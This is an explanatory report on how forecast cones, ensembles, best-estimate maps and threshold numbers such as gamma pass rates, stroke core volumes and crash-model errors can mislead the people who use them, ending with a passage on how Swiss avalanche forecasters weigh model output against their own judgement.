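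Several broadcasters removed the line. Broad and colleagues quote one Miami meteorologist who was concerned that it conveyed more certainty than the forecast had. NOAA's literature review *Cone of Uncertainty* notes that the hurricane centre offered a version without the line in 2007 and made it the default on its website in 2009.

### Mistaking the width for the size of the storm

Removing the centre line does not prevent other misreadings. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) summarises a 2016 experiment in which Ruginski and others asked people to estimate how much damage a hurricane would do at a given location. Each person saw one of five displays: a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone whose colour varied with probability, a single track, or an ensemble of possible tracks.

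People who saw any of the three cones expected more damage along the middle of the track later in the forecast than earlier, while those who saw the ensemble expected less. The cones differed in their lines and colours but all grew wider with time, so the width was the likely cause.

Damage could mean a larger storm or a stronger one, so Padilla and colleagues asked about size and wind speed separately. They analysed answers from 179 students in Utah, very few of whom had experienced a hurricane. Each student saw either cones or ensembles, with a red dot for an oil rig and a symbol for the storm's current size or wind speed. The students had to assume that the hurricane would hit the rig and choose the size or wind speed it would have when it got there. Neither display gave any information about changes in size or wind speed, so the accurate answer was "no change".

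For rigs at the centre of the track, cone viewers increased their size estimates by 0.69 steps more on a nine-step scale than ensemble viewers did. Each circle on the scale was 30% larger than the one before, so the difference amounts to a storm about 20% larger. Cone viewers also raised their wind estimates by 0.85 steps more. Afterwards, 70% of cone viewers said the display showed the hurricane growing over time, compared with 39% of ensemble viewers.

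Visualization researchers call this kind of mistake a *deterministic construal error*. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reading a display as if it contained no uncertainty. Readers mistake a range of possible positions for one large object. This is easy to do on a map because most shapes on it, such as coastlines and lakes, do have a physical size. Padilla and colleagues therefore suggest that summary displays work best where nobody could mistake a statistical boundary for a physical one.

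The ensemble was better on this point, but people still misunderstood it. Both displays widen to show that the forecasters become less certain about the path as time passes. Only 53% of those who saw the ensemble said this, compared with 39% of those who saw the cone.

Ensemble viewers' estimates of wind speed at a rig also fell with its distance from the centre of the track, about twice as steeply as cone viewers' estimates did. Padilla and colleagues take this as a sign that people had grasped the underlying probabilities. But the students had been told to assume that the storm hit the rig, so they should have estimated the same wind speed at the edge as in the middle. They seem to have confused how likely the storm was to reach a rig with how strong it would be on arrival.

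### When a track crosses the oil rig

A feature of an image is *salient* if it draws the eye, whether or not it matters. Padilla and colleagues ran their displays through a computer model of visual attention, which identified the cone's border and centre line and the spread of the ensemble's tracks as salient. They did not record where people looked, but they suspected that an individual track could attract too much attention, just as the cone's border seemed to.

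To test this, they showed 43 students ensembles with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast, where the tracks were denser. One of the two rigs always lay on a drawn track.

Students chose the nearer rig 99.7% of the time when it lay on a track, and 64% of the time when the farther rig did. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model; the raw percentages were 98% and 56%.

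The researchers then repeated the test with 35 students who could also answer "equal damage". When the farther rig lay on a track, these students chose the nearer one in only 182 of 560 trials, or 33%. (The published estimate is 55% because it leaves out the "equal damage" answers.) When the nearer rig lay on a track, they chose it in 480 of 560 trials.

A track through a rig carries little information because the drawn tracks are only a sample of the storm's possible paths. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 simulated paths and draws 20 of them. A different 20 would cross different places, though the forecast would be the same. The density of tracks near a rig is a much better guide to its risk than whether one of them passes through it.

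Drawing every path would make a single track less conspicuous. One of the 11 data journalists in Garro and colleagues' workshop mentioned doing this with 1,000 simulations when the group discussed alternatives to the cone. But tracks that lie too close together are hard to tell apart. The journalists also worried about a "completeness illusion" in maps of war zones, where readers may assume that the plotted points show every battle. People who feel safe because no track crosses their town are making a similar mistake.

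### The edge of the cone

People make the equivalent mistake with the cone when they feel safe just outside its border, which researchers call the *containment effect*. Henson reports a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, led by Scotney Evans of the University of Miami, in which nearly half assumed that the cone showed all of a hurricane's potential tracks. On some questions, better-educated people were more likely to be wrong.

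Less than 36 hours before Hurricane Ian made landfall in 2022, the official track led to the Tampa Bay area, but the storm veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone and struck near Fort Myers, as Charley had. Its storm surge, the seawater that the wind drives ashore, caused major flooding well outside the cone. A resident who believed that the cone enclosed all the danger would have been wrong even if the storm's centre had stayed in the middle.

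Witt, Clegg and colleagues, in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, tested whether animated tracks would reduce the influence of the cone's edge on people's decisions. They asked 40 students to decide whether to evacuate a town. In some trials the students saw a cone. In others they saw 18 small squares move quickly across the screen towards the coast, each following one possible path and leaving no trail. Twelve of the 18 stayed within the area the cone would have covered.

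The students evacuated towns just outside the cone's border less often than towns just inside it. Based on the published regression estimates, the drop was about 27 percentage points with the cone and 9 with the moving squares. These towns were on average only half a centimetre from the border, on cones between 4.7 and 9.4 cm wide, so the real difference in risk was small. The instructions had explained that the cone contained only 67% of the predicted paths, but the effect evidently remained.

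In the middle of the forecast area, students evacuated the town 94% of the time with the cone and 72% with the squares. Witt and colleagues consider the lower rate potentially undesirable, but it is hard to say which rate was better because the instructions described the consequences of a wrong decision only in general terms. Students who saw the squares evacuated central towns less often as the possible paths spread out, which makes sense because a wider spread lowers the risk to any one town. The evacuation rate with the cone stayed high whatever the spread.

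The comparison slightly favored the cone, which stayed visible until the student answered, while the squares crossed the screen once, in about 0.15 seconds. No group saw ordinary drawn tracks, so the experiment can't show whether the animation helped or whether any ensemble would have had the same effect.

The hurricane centre's experimental 90% cone keeps the border but makes it a more reliable guide to where the storm's centre will go. The border still doesn't show where to expect flooding or wind, and people just outside it might feel even safer than they do now.

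### A best estimate at every place

Many maps show just one estimate for each location, so they have no cone or tracks to misread. Such a map looks far more informative than a single number, but each estimate is still a point prediction.

*Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (Preston and Ma, 2020) studied the problem with maps of fine-particle pollution. Sensors measure the air at scattered points, and software fills in the gaps. Preston and Ma used kriging, which gives both a best estimate and a standard deviation for each square of the map. A standard map shows only the best estimate, coloured by health category.

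A made-up example shows what this leaves out. On the air-quality index, healthy adults should cut back on outdoor activity above 150. Suppose the best estimate for a neighbourhood is 140, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20. The chance that the true value is above 150 is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

(150 − 140) / 20 = 0.5

which is about 31%. If 100 neighbourhoods all have the same estimate, about 31 of them should be above the limit, but the map colours none of them that way. Each estimate may be the best available for its own neighbourhood, while the map as a whole gives a badly wrong idea of how many places are over the limit.

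Preston and Ma showed 17 people from their local community six maps for each of five real pollution episodes. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they would reduce their plans to run or cycle outside. The average was 4.76 with the best-estimate map, 4.92 when the map also showed the sensor readings, and between 5.32 and 5.61 with the four maps that showed uncertainty. One of these four displayed nine possible versions of the map side by side, from best to worst. Participants were also more confident in their answers when they could see the uncertainty.

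This is modest evidence that hiding the range makes people less cautious. The sample was small, and the best-estimate map always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. More caution also doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. The map that produced the most caution outlined a case worse than the best estimate but didn't outline a better one, so it was very unlikely to reassure anyone. Another map mixed small coloured dots, which gave people an impression of "a lot of bad dots".

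### Choosing between an ensemble and a summary

Padilla and colleagues recommend ensembles for judging patterns and whole areas, such as which stretch of coast faces the greatest risk or whether the likely paths fall into two groups. A cone can't show two groups, because it has one outline around one predicted track. An emergency manager deciding where to station crews along a coast would therefore do better with an ensemble. The recommendation is partly a guess, because the rig experiments tested only specific points.

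A summary is more useful when its boundary matches the decision. Someone who has to obey an evacuation order needs to know where the evacuation zone ends, and that boundary is sharp. The forecast cone suits the more limited purpose of showing people roughly where the storm's centre may go and whether to keep watching the forecast.

The best display may also change as an event develops, though researchers disagree about the order. Witt and colleagues suggest showing animated tracks first, so that people over a wide area begin to prepare, and a cone later, to persuade those in the most likely path to leave. The New Zealand eye-tracking study, *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, recommends merged danger zones early and separate outlines of each hazard later.

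The difference probably reflects what people need to know near the end. For a hurricane, Witt and colleagues want people in the middle to leave, and the cone encouraged that. Near a volcano, falling ash and a lava flow can call for different responses, so a single high-danger zone may not be enough. The New Zealand study also found that early maps, which are more uncertain, took more mental effort to read, which is another reason to keep them simple. Neither study tested switching displays during an event.

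Most members of the public want to know about one place, and neither a cone nor a set of tracks shows that well. The National Hurricane Center's flood map does this better. For each location, it shows the height that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding, which the centre describes as a reasonable worst case for that location. A homeowner can use that figure directly. But a single storm is unlikely to flood the whole coast to those heights, so a planner who added up the water across the map would prepare for a disaster larger than a one-in-ten case.

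Some of the data journalists suggested colouring wind maps by the probability of hurricane-force winds. That would remove the misleading border, but the wildfire experiments with transparent overlays suggest that people may think a pale colour means safety. Someone with only one house to protect could avoid both problems by looking up a single number, the probability for that address.

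## What happens when a safety rule is written as a single number?

A homeowner who looks up the flood risk for one address has chosen a number that fits the decision. Professionals often have to use one that someone else chose, because their protocols allow a treatment or design when a number calculated from a full map is on the right side of a limit. There is good evidence from radiotherapy, stroke medicine and structural engineering that these numbers can leave out something important, but much less evidence on whether people trust them too much.

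### What a dose-volume histogram leaves out

Before radiotherapy, a planning system calculates the dose in every voxel, or small block of tissue, in units called gray (Gy). Hospitals can't set a limit for each voxel, so they set limits on the dose-volume histogram of each organ. As Puri (2025), in *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity*, explains, this is a curve that gives, for each dose d,

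V(d) = volume of the organ receiving at least d ÷ total volume of the organ

A limit applies to one point on the curve. For example, V(33 Gy) ≤ 10% means that no more than a tenth of the organ may receive 33 Gy or more.

V(33 Gy), the percentage of an organ's volume that receives at least 33 Gy, does not depend on where in the organ the dose falls. If 50 of an organ's 1,000 voxels receive 40 Gy and the rest receive 10 Gy, V(33 Gy) is 5% whether those 50 voxels form a patch on one wall, a ring around the organ or a scatter of single points. Swapping the doses of any two voxels leaves the whole dose-volume curve unchanged.

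The histogram is not a sufficient summary because harm depends on more than how much tissue receives each dose. Puri points out that some parts of an organ are more sensitive to radiation than others, and that neighbouring regions can affect each other's response. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) write in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* that different plans for the same patient can have nearly the same histogram, and that clinicians often judge a plan by its "look", including where the hot spots are.

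A rule that took location into account would need evidence about which parts of each organ matter most. Researchers are looking for that evidence by comparing the dose at each voxel in patients who did and didn't develop side effects. Puri considers the resulting maps useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not yet for deciding treatment.

### Limits that depend on the size of the organ

Sinclair Smith, Gagne and colleagues (2025), in *Using deep learning generated CBCT contours for online dose assessment*, estimated the doses to the bladder and rectum of 40 prostate patients over 200 treatment sessions in Victoria, Canada. Patients are supposed to arrive with a full bladder, but its volume varies from day to day. If 20 cm³ of the bladder receives at least 33 Gy, that is 10% of a 200 cm³ bladder but 20% of a 100 cm³ one. All the major breaches of the bladder's percentage limits happened when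 the bladder was less than two thirds of its planned size. An enlarged rectum usually met its percentage limits, because the same irradiated volume was a smaller share of the total.

The hospital also used bladder size as a stand-in for dose. Before each session, therapists judged from a scan whether the bladder had at least two thirds of its planned volume. In 50 sessions, the estimated volume of bladder receiving 37 Gy or more exceeded the hospital's outer limit of 10 cm³. The bladder was smaller than two thirds of its planned volume in only 10 of them, so even a perfect size check would have missed the other 40. The direction the bladder wall had moved mattered more than the bladder's size.

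These doses are approximate because the researchers laid the planned dose over each day's scan without recalculating it. They also judged each session as if the organs had been in that position for the whole course.

### How the gamma index compares two dose maps

A plan that meets its dose limits is safe only if the machine can deliver it. To check this, physicists often deliver the plan to a phantom, a test object with detectors, and compare the measured dose with the calculated one. Subtracting one dose map from the other works badly where the dose falls steeply, because a harmless shift of a millimetre can produce a large difference.

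The gamma index allows for small errors in both dose and position. For a measured point, the software looks at nearby points in the calculated dose and works out

Γ = √[(distance ÷ 2 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 3%)²]

for each of them. The smallest result is the point's gamma index, and the point passes if it is 1 or less. For example, a measured dose that is 4% too low fails if the software compares it only with the calculated dose at the same place, because 4 ÷ 3 is more than 1. But if the calculated dose 1 mm away differs from the measured dose by only 1.5%, then Γ is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 and the point passes.

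The gamma pass rate is the share of points that pass, usually excluding those that receive less than 10% of a reference dose. An American task group, TG-218, set the best-known limits in Miften, Olch and colleagues (2018), *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA*. At 3% and 2 mm, a pass rate below 95% is outside the tolerance limit, which means something may have changed and the physicist should investigate. A rate below 90% is outside the action limit, where the deviation may put the patient at risk and someone has to decide whether to treat.

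The same 3% and 2 mm apply everywhere, although errors matter more in some places than in others. Miften and colleagues suggest that a tumour might need a dose accurate to 3% while some muscle could tolerate an error of 10%. Ideally the criteria would differ by organ, but a phantom absorbs radiation differently from the patient, so the dose pattern in it doesn't line up with the patient's organs. The test also can't detect a wrongly drawn organ or a badly positioned patient.

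### A high pass rate with failures in the wrong place

Suppose a physicist compares 10,000 points, of which 500 are in the tumour. If half of the tumour points fail and all the others pass, the pass rate is 97.5%, comfortably within the tolerance limit.

Real plans can show a milder version of this. In 30 head-and-neck plans analysed in *From 2D to 3D gamma passing rate tolerance and action limits*, the average pass rate was 97.4% for the whole plan but 89.2% for the target volume, which is the tumour plus a safety margin. The lowest rates were 86.4% for a whole plan and 53.9% for a target. The researchers also calculated action limits from the spread of their own results. A limit derived this way reflects what is usual, which may not be safe. The limit for the target was 49.6%, so a plan in which half the target points failed would still have been acceptable.

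The result also depends on the criterion. *Evaluation of ThinkQA (v2.0.1.11) as an online secondary dose check* used a second program to recalculate the dose for 226 treatment sessions. In the high-dose region, 93% of the plans had a pass rate above 95% under a criterion of 3% and 2 mm, but only 25% did at 2% and 2 mm. In the other regions, nearly all the plans reached 95% under both criteria. The plans may have been fine, since earlier film measurements had passed at 2% and 2 mm.

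The action limit also depends on the equipment. *Implementing log file‐based patient‐specific QA for VMAT plans* calculated local action limits for four checking systems at 2% and 2 mm, and they ranged from 79% to 91%. A plan with a pass rate of 85% would be acceptable on only two of the four systems.

Sinclair Smith and colleagues also used gamma to test whether their shortcut of laying the planned dose over a new scan was accurate enough. For ten patients, they simulated a 4 mm shift, a rectum full of air, or both, and compared the shortcut with a full recalculation. The average pass rate was above 96% in every scenario, even with criteria of 2% and 2 mm. Points tended to fail at the skin when there was a shift, and in the rectum when it contained air. The researchers applied the shift to both dose maps, so the high pass rates don't mean that gamma missed a 4 mm error.

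The experiment shows how a high pass rate can hide a difference in one organ. When the rectum was full of air and the dose moved towards it, the average pass rate was 96.2%. But for one patient, the shortcut and the recalculation differed by 6.6 cm³ in the volume of rectum receiving at least 36 Gy. The hospital's outer limit for that volume was 2 cm³. The researchers call this scenario unrealistic because nobody would deliberately move the dose towards the rectum. In the more realistic case of air without a shift, the average difference was 0.29 cm³, which the hospital's doctors considered unimportant.

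Miften and colleagues therefore tell physicists to check where the failing points are. A plan below the action limit may still be acceptable if the failing points are where the difference has no clinical importance. If they are spread through the target or a critical organ at doses that matter, the hospital shouldn't use the plan.

### How hospitals use the pass rate

Tran, Larouche and colleagues (2026), in *COMP Report*, surveyed Canadian radiotherapy centres in 2024, and 45 of 50 replied. Gamma was the main method of analysis for almost every kind of measurement. Most centres had adopted the 95% tolerance limit, but for routine treatments most allowed a distance of 3 mm instead of 2 mm, which lets points pass more easily. For nearly all the measuring tools, most users also switched on optional software features that can change the pass rate. A pass rate of 96% may therefore not mean the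 same thing at different centres.

The strongest evidence that hospitals' checks can miss serious errors comes from outside audits. Tran and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kry and others in which hospitals irradiated a standard phantom and an independent body measured the dose. Of 337 audits, 18 failed, even though the criteria were lenient, requiring only 85% of points to agree within 7% and 4 mm. The hospitals' own checks had caught only one of the 18. These misses reflect the whole checking process, including the measurements and the choice of limits, so it isn't clear how much the pass rate contributed.

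### Plans that meet every limit

A plan can meet all its dose limits and still give healthy organs more radiation than necessary. For *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance* (2022), Cao, Gronberg and colleagues had planners deliberately make 25 such plans for head-and-neck cancer. An automated check then used earlier high-quality plans to predict an achievable dose-volume histogram for each organ. It flagged any structure, usually an organ, whose mean dose was above the predicted range.

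The check flagged 45 structures in 22 of the plans. New plans showed that all 22 could be improved, so meeting the fixed limits was a poor guide to quality. Three radiation oncologists, who hadn't seen the predictions, examined the dose slice by slice along with the histograms. At least one of them objected to each of 63 structures, including 40 of the 45 that the automated check had flagged and 23 that it had missed.

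The 23 misses had different causes, and not all of them were errors visible to the oncologists on the map but not in the numbers. Cao and colleagues attribute at least two to inaccurate predictions. Others reflected differences in practice, such as one oncologist's stricter view of the dose to the jaw. A structure also counted if only one of the three oncologists objected, so the total was larger than it would have been under a majority vote.

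### Stroke volumes that match while the locations don't

RAPID marks the core on a stroke patient's perfusion map using a cutoff for blood flow, but other programs use different quantities. Koopman, Hoving and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of Four Different CT Perfusion Thresholds for Ischemic Core Volume*, tested four settings in a Philips program, all based partly on blood volume. All 55 patients had a clot removed, and an MRI about a day later showed a median of 10 mL of dead tissue.

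| Setting | Median core volume | Patients with core overestimated by more than 50 mL | Median overlap with the MRI (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 mL | 4% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 11 mL | 4% | 0.17 |
| 3 (the default) | 42 mL | 27% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10 mL | 2% | 0.19 |

The last column gives the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two regions overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume of one region + volume of the other)

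The Dice score is 1 when two regions match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap. If both regions are 10 mL, a Dice score of 0.19 means they share only 1.9 mL. Setting 4 therefore gave exactly the right median volume but marked mostly the wrong tissue.

There were also large errors for individual patients, which the matching medians don't show because overestimates in some patients can balance underestimates in others. Agreement on volume was better among the 29 patients whose blood flow had been fully restored. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.71 with setting 4, compared with 0.38 for all the patients. But the median overlap in this group was still only 0.23.

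Part of the mismatch may arise because the stroke can grow between the two scans, and because a small misalignment greatly reduces the overlap of small or scattered regions. Even so, the study gives a reason to be cautious about the map as well as the number. The DEFUSE 3 rule uses only volumes, so it can give the right answer even if the software marks the right amount of tissue in the wrong place. But a doctor who uses the map to see whether the core includes an area that controls speech needs the location to be right.

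### What distorts the volumes

Patient movement can corrupt the calculation, because a point's dye curve then mixes signals from different pieces of tissue. A scan that ends too early cuts the dye curve short. Software calculates blood volume from the area under that curve, so the blood volume can look too low and the core too large. Vagal, Wintermark and colleagues (2019), in *Automated CT perfusion imaging for acute ischemic stroke*, warn that software can misclassify tissue in either direction.

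The software can also overestimate the core when the scan is technically sound. Soon after a stroke begins, flow may be very low in tissue that would survive if doctors reopened the artery quickly. Koopman and colleagues call this a "ghost core" and consider overestimation the more dangerous error, because doctors may withhold treatment from someone it would help.

Differences between programs can also determine whether a patient qualifies for treatment. Koopman and colleagues cite a comparison of four programs in which the estimated core differed by up to 33 mL. One program could estimate a patient's core at 50 mL and another at 83 mL, and only the lower estimate meets the 70 mL limit in DEFUSE 3.

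### Current rules for stroke treatment

The 70 mL limit kept patients with larger cores out of DEFUSE 3, so the trial couldn't show whether they would benefit too. Later trials, including SELECT2 and ANGEL-ASPECT, enrolled patients with large cores and found that removing the clot within 24 hours of the start of the stroke helped them. Koopman and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a large core alone shouldn't absolutely rule out treatment.

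American guidance has since moved in the same direction. The 2026 guideline by Prabhakaran and colleagues expands the use of thrombectomy in patients with large cores, according to the American Heart Association's *2026 Acute Ischemic Stroke Guideline Series*. For clot-dissolving drugs, the time since the stroke began determines whether doctors need a mismatch measurement. HealthDay's *Guideline Updated for Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that eligible patients with disabling symptoms should get the drug within 4.5 hours without advanced imaging. The neuroradiologist Jeremy Heit told Hall (2026) that the most significant change was extending the window to nine hours for patients with a mismatch on perfusion imaging or MRI.

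A hospital that still refuses thrombectomy to every patient with an infarct core above 70 mL would now deny some of them a treatment that the guideline supports, even if its software measured their cores perfectly.

### Crash models with a small average error

Engineers face a similar problem when they judge a fast model by its average error. Simulating a car crash in full can take 10 to 15 hours, so car makers are developing surrogate models, which learn from these simulations to predict the result in seconds. In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested eight surrogates on a car sliding sideways into a pole. Each predicted the movement of about 280,000 points on the car's structure.

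The researchers measured the error over the whole structure as the square root of the average squared error at all points. They also measured the survival space, which indicates how much room is left for the occupant. It is the distance between a point on the post behind the front door and a point on the tunnel along the middle of the floor.

A small average error doesn't guarantee an accurate survival space. Suppose a surrogate is perfect except for a patch of 280 points around the door post, where it is wrong by 50 mm. The patch is 0.1% of the structure, so the average error is √(0.001 × 50²) = 1.6 mm, half that of the best model in the study. The survival space could still be wrong by 50 mm.

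| Surrogate | Average error over the structure | Mean error in survival space | Standard deviation of the survival-space error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshGeoFLARE | 3.20 mm | −4.2 mm | 10.1 mm |
| GeoTransolver | 4.12 mm | −0.9 mm | 10.3 mm |
| MeshTransolver | 13.60 mm | +46.0 mm | 15.2 mm |
| MeshGraphNet | 16.23 mm | −5.6 mm | 50.5 mm |

A positive error in survival space is the dangerous kind, because the surrogate predicts more room than the full simulation does. MeshTransolver overestimated the space by 46 mm on average, but its error over the structure was also large, which would have warned an engineer. None of the eight surrogates had both a small error over the structure and a badly wrong survival space, so the made-up patch describes a possible failure that the study did not observe.

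The results show that the two measures can rank models differently. MeshGraphNet was worse than MeshTransolver over the whole structure, but its mean error in survival space was much closer to zero. That mean is misleading because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Even MeshGeoFLARE, the best surrogate over the whole structure, sometimes made the unsafe error of predicting too much survival space. If its errors follow a normal distribution, it would do so for about a third of designs.

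GeoTransolver did well on both measures, but when the researchers looked at its predicted shapes, they found small irregularities that neither number showed. These irregularities made the deformation harder to interpret.

### A bridge as strong as its weakest part

To check an old bridge, an engineer compares the strength of each part with the load it has to carry. The strength divided by the load is the compliance factor, and the part complies with the building code if the factor is at least 1. In *Bayesian Surrogates for Risk-Aware Pre-Assessment of Aging Bridge Portfolios*, Kuhn, Bischof and colleagues (2025) trained a tool to predict the lowest factor anywhere in a concrete frame bridge. It gives separate minimums for the concrete in bending, the reinforcing steel in bending, and shear, where parts of the structure tend to slide past each other.

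The minimum suits this decision much better than an average. If 999 parts have a factor of 2 and one has a factor of 0.8, the average is almost 2, but the bridge doesn't comply. The minimum is enough to determine whether the bridge complies but not to plan repairs, because a bridge with 300 weak parts could have the same minimum as a bridge with one.

The engineer can't look at a map to find out, because the tool predicts the minimums directly from features such as the span and the thickness of the concrete. It does show how uncertain each prediction is, and it sorts bridges using a lower bound:

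lower bound = predicted factor − 2 × adjusted standard deviation

A bridge is red if the predicted factor is below 1, orange if the prediction is at least 1 but the lower bound is below 1, and green if the lower bound is at least 1. For example, a bridge with a predicted factor of 1.2 is green if the adjusted standard deviation is 0.05, which gives a lower bound of 1.1. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the lower bound is 0.9 and the bridge is orange.

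The tool is much less accurate for shear than for the reinforcing steel, because shear failure depends on abrupt local effects. Among bridges with a true factor between 0.5 and 1.5, its typical error was 0.60 for shear and 0.10 for steel. Its standard deviations were also too small, so the researchers multiplied them by 2.8 for shear and 1.3 for steel.

In a test on a Swiss railway underpass, the tool rated the structure orange because of shear. A detailed analysis then showed that the underpass complied, although under a simpler standard method it would have needed strengthening. The Swiss Federal Railways estimated the saving at about $370,000. This one favourable case provides little evidence about the most serious kind of mistake, which is wrongly rating a bridge green. Engineers don't analyse green bridges further at that stage, so they could easily overlook the error.

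### Do people rely on these numbers too much?

The audits and simulations show that a single number can fail to reflect an important error, but they don't show that anyone relied on the number too much. For example, a doctor who decided against a thrombectomy because of a 75 mL core soon after DEFUSE 3 may have made a choice that now looks wrong, but was following the evidence of the time.

Some evidence from radiotherapy suggests that professionals don't simply obey the limits. In the Canadian survey, only one of the 45 centres said it never treated a patient with a plan that had failed its check. In the others, a physicist or doctor could approve such a plan after considering the circumstances. The oncologists in Cao's study criticised plans that met every dose limit, although they knew their task was to look for weaknesses.

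Physicists who overrule failures don't necessarily question passes, however, and the survey doesn't report how closely they examine plans that pass. Of the 24 centres that had cut back on measurements, 79% said one reason was that they had done enough of them without finding a failure. That record is reassuring only if the measurements would have detected a fault. In Kry's audits, hospitals' own checks missed 17 of 18 failures, so a long run of passes may be due more to weak checks than to sound treatments. Only a third of the centres that had cut back took part in independent audits or tested the whole treatment process from start to finish.

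Baroudi and colleagues warn of automation bias in radiotherapy planning, but they cite a study of a computerised diagnostic system. In 6% of cases in that study, clinicians dropped their own correct decision and followed the system's wrong advice. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with a pass rate or a dose limit.

### Why hospitals keep using thresholds

People who judge by eye make many mistakes too. In the prostate study, the bladder was smaller than two thirds of its planned volume in 59 sessions, and therapists noticed this in only 23. They also had to check whether the rectum bulged forward. That visual rule, applied correctly, would have identified 71% of the sessions with a major breach of the rectum's 36 Gy limit, but the therapists identified only 25%. Sinclair Smith and colleagues suggest that therapists missed problems because volume is hard to estimate from flat slices,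 and because staff were short of time and reluctant to delay a busy clinic.

Expert review is also inconsistent. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who met to review treatment plans missed 45% of the errors researchers had planted. In another study they cite, three physicians compared 20 pairs of plans, and all three preferred the same plan in only half of the pairs. A threshold at least gives the same answer for the same plan, whoever is on duty, as long as the software and its settings stay the same.

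Speed can make a treatment more accurate as well as cheaper. While therapists did the visual checks, the prostate patients waited on the treatment table for two to six minutes with their bladders still filling. The team in Victoria wants to replace those checks with software that calculates the day's dose-volume figures in less than a minute. The figures would reveal the 40 breaches that a check of the bladder's size can't detect, though they still wouldn't show which part of the bladder received the most radiation.

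## How do expert forecasters combine point predictions with model maps?

Every day, forecasters of avalanches, storms and floods have to turn a mixture of maps and single predictions into a warning, without a preset limit like the one for a radiotherapy pass rate. In interviews, they describe using each kind of output to check the other. Researchers know much less about how much weight forecasters give to each. The evidence comes from interviews, official inquiries and comparisons of forecasts with what happened, and none of it from experiments that varied whether forecasters saw a number or a map.

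### From weather stations to a danger map

Switzerland's avalanche forecasters use a map that software builds from point predictions. *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The country has 147 automatic weather stations for this purpose, most of them at the height where avalanches start. For each station, a physical model called SNOWPACK uses measurements and a weather forecast to calculate the layers in the snow on flat ground and on four imaginary slopes facing north, east, south and west.

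Three machine-learning models then reduce the layers to probabilities. The danger-level model estimates the chance of each danger level from 1 (low) to 4 (high). The instability model estimates how likely each layer is to be unstable under a skier and keeps only the highest probability. The natural-avalanche model combines that probability with the amount of new snow to estimate the chance of an avalanche that nobody triggers.

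The software fills in the map between stations using regression kriging, a version of the method behind the air-quality maps. It estimates how the probability changes with elevation, then adjusts for whether nearby stations are above or below that trend. The adjustment is added to the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies the odds themselves. In a made-up example, a slope's elevation alone gives a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If nearby stations have about twice the odds expected from their elevations, the software roughly doubles the slope's odds, to 6 to 7, which is a probability of about 46%.

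The resulting map looks more detailed than it is. It accounts for elevation and the direction a slope faces, but not for gullies, ridges or other local terrain. In an interview with Hartl (2025) for *World of Science*, Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher at the Swiss avalanche institute SLF, called everything between the stations "a kind of smearing of point information". A red patch between two stations therefore adds no evidence beyond the stations' own figures, although the map makes regional patterns easier to see.

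### A danger level from two forecasters and a model

Two SLF forecasters and the danger-level model each propose a level for the next day, and the team starts its discussion from the median. Each level is divided into finer steps, so if one forecaster proposes 3+, the other 4− and the model 3+, the discussion starts from 3+. A forecaster who disagrees has to persuade the others. The team can leave the model out if it is fairly sure the model is wrong.

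Using the median limits the model's influence. When the forecasters agree, the model can't move the starting point, and when they disagree, the result stays within the range of their two proposals. With an average, an extreme model value could change the result even when both forecasters had chosen the same level.

The three proposals are not fully independent, however. The forecasters look at the other models while preparing, and all the models depend on the same SNOWPACK simulations. If SNOWPACK misses a weak layer, the error can lower both the model's proposal and a forecaster's, and so enter the median twice. A radiologist who treats a score and its heatmap as two opinions makes a similar mistake.

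Techel partly guards against this by checking some of the individual points behind the map. He never relies on the instability model's output alone, and also checks the simulated snow layers at some stations to see whether they look plausible. When a model disagrees with him, he asks whether he has overlooked something or the model lacks information. For example, the danger-level model has no information about avalanches that have already happened, so after reports of large ones he is inclined to trust his own assessment.

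When an old weak layer is slowly becoming safer, the model often lowers the danger level from 3 to 2 sooner than the forecasters do. Techel said the forecasters did not know whether they were being too cautious or the model was failing to detect the weak layer.

Techel also stressed that forecasters need to know how each model was trained. For example, radar detections suggested that the natural-avalanche model reacts slightly late. He thought this was probably because it was trained on data from human observers, who often notice avalanches some time after they happen.

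This is the account of one forecaster, who also helps bring the models into use. It doesn't show how often the model changes the published level.

### Are the forecasters better than the models?

The public bulletin was slightly better than the models at separating dangerous conditions from ordinary ones. Techel and his co-authors tested this over three winters, from 2022/23 to 2024/25, with 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 that people had triggered. They also chose 709 reference points across the Swiss Alps to represent the usual range of conditions. For each forecast category, they calculated

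event ratio = avalanches in the category ÷ reference cases in the category

If a forecast is useful, this ratio should rise steeply from the safest category to the most dangerous. To make the models comparable with the bulletin, the researchers divided each model's probabilities into categories of the same size as the bulletin's. For example, the bulletin gave 36% of the reference cases danger level 1, so the lowest 36% of the instability model's probabilities became its first category.

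The table shows how many times larger the event ratio typically became from one category to the next. The bulletin has a range of values because the researchers compared it with each model on a slightly different set of days.

| Forecast | Natural avalanches | Avalanches triggered by people |
|---|---|---|
| Public bulletin | 2.20–2.26 | 1.53–1.67 |
| Danger-level model | 2.0 | about 1.5 |
| Instability model | 1.63 | about 1.5 |
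| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 | not tested |

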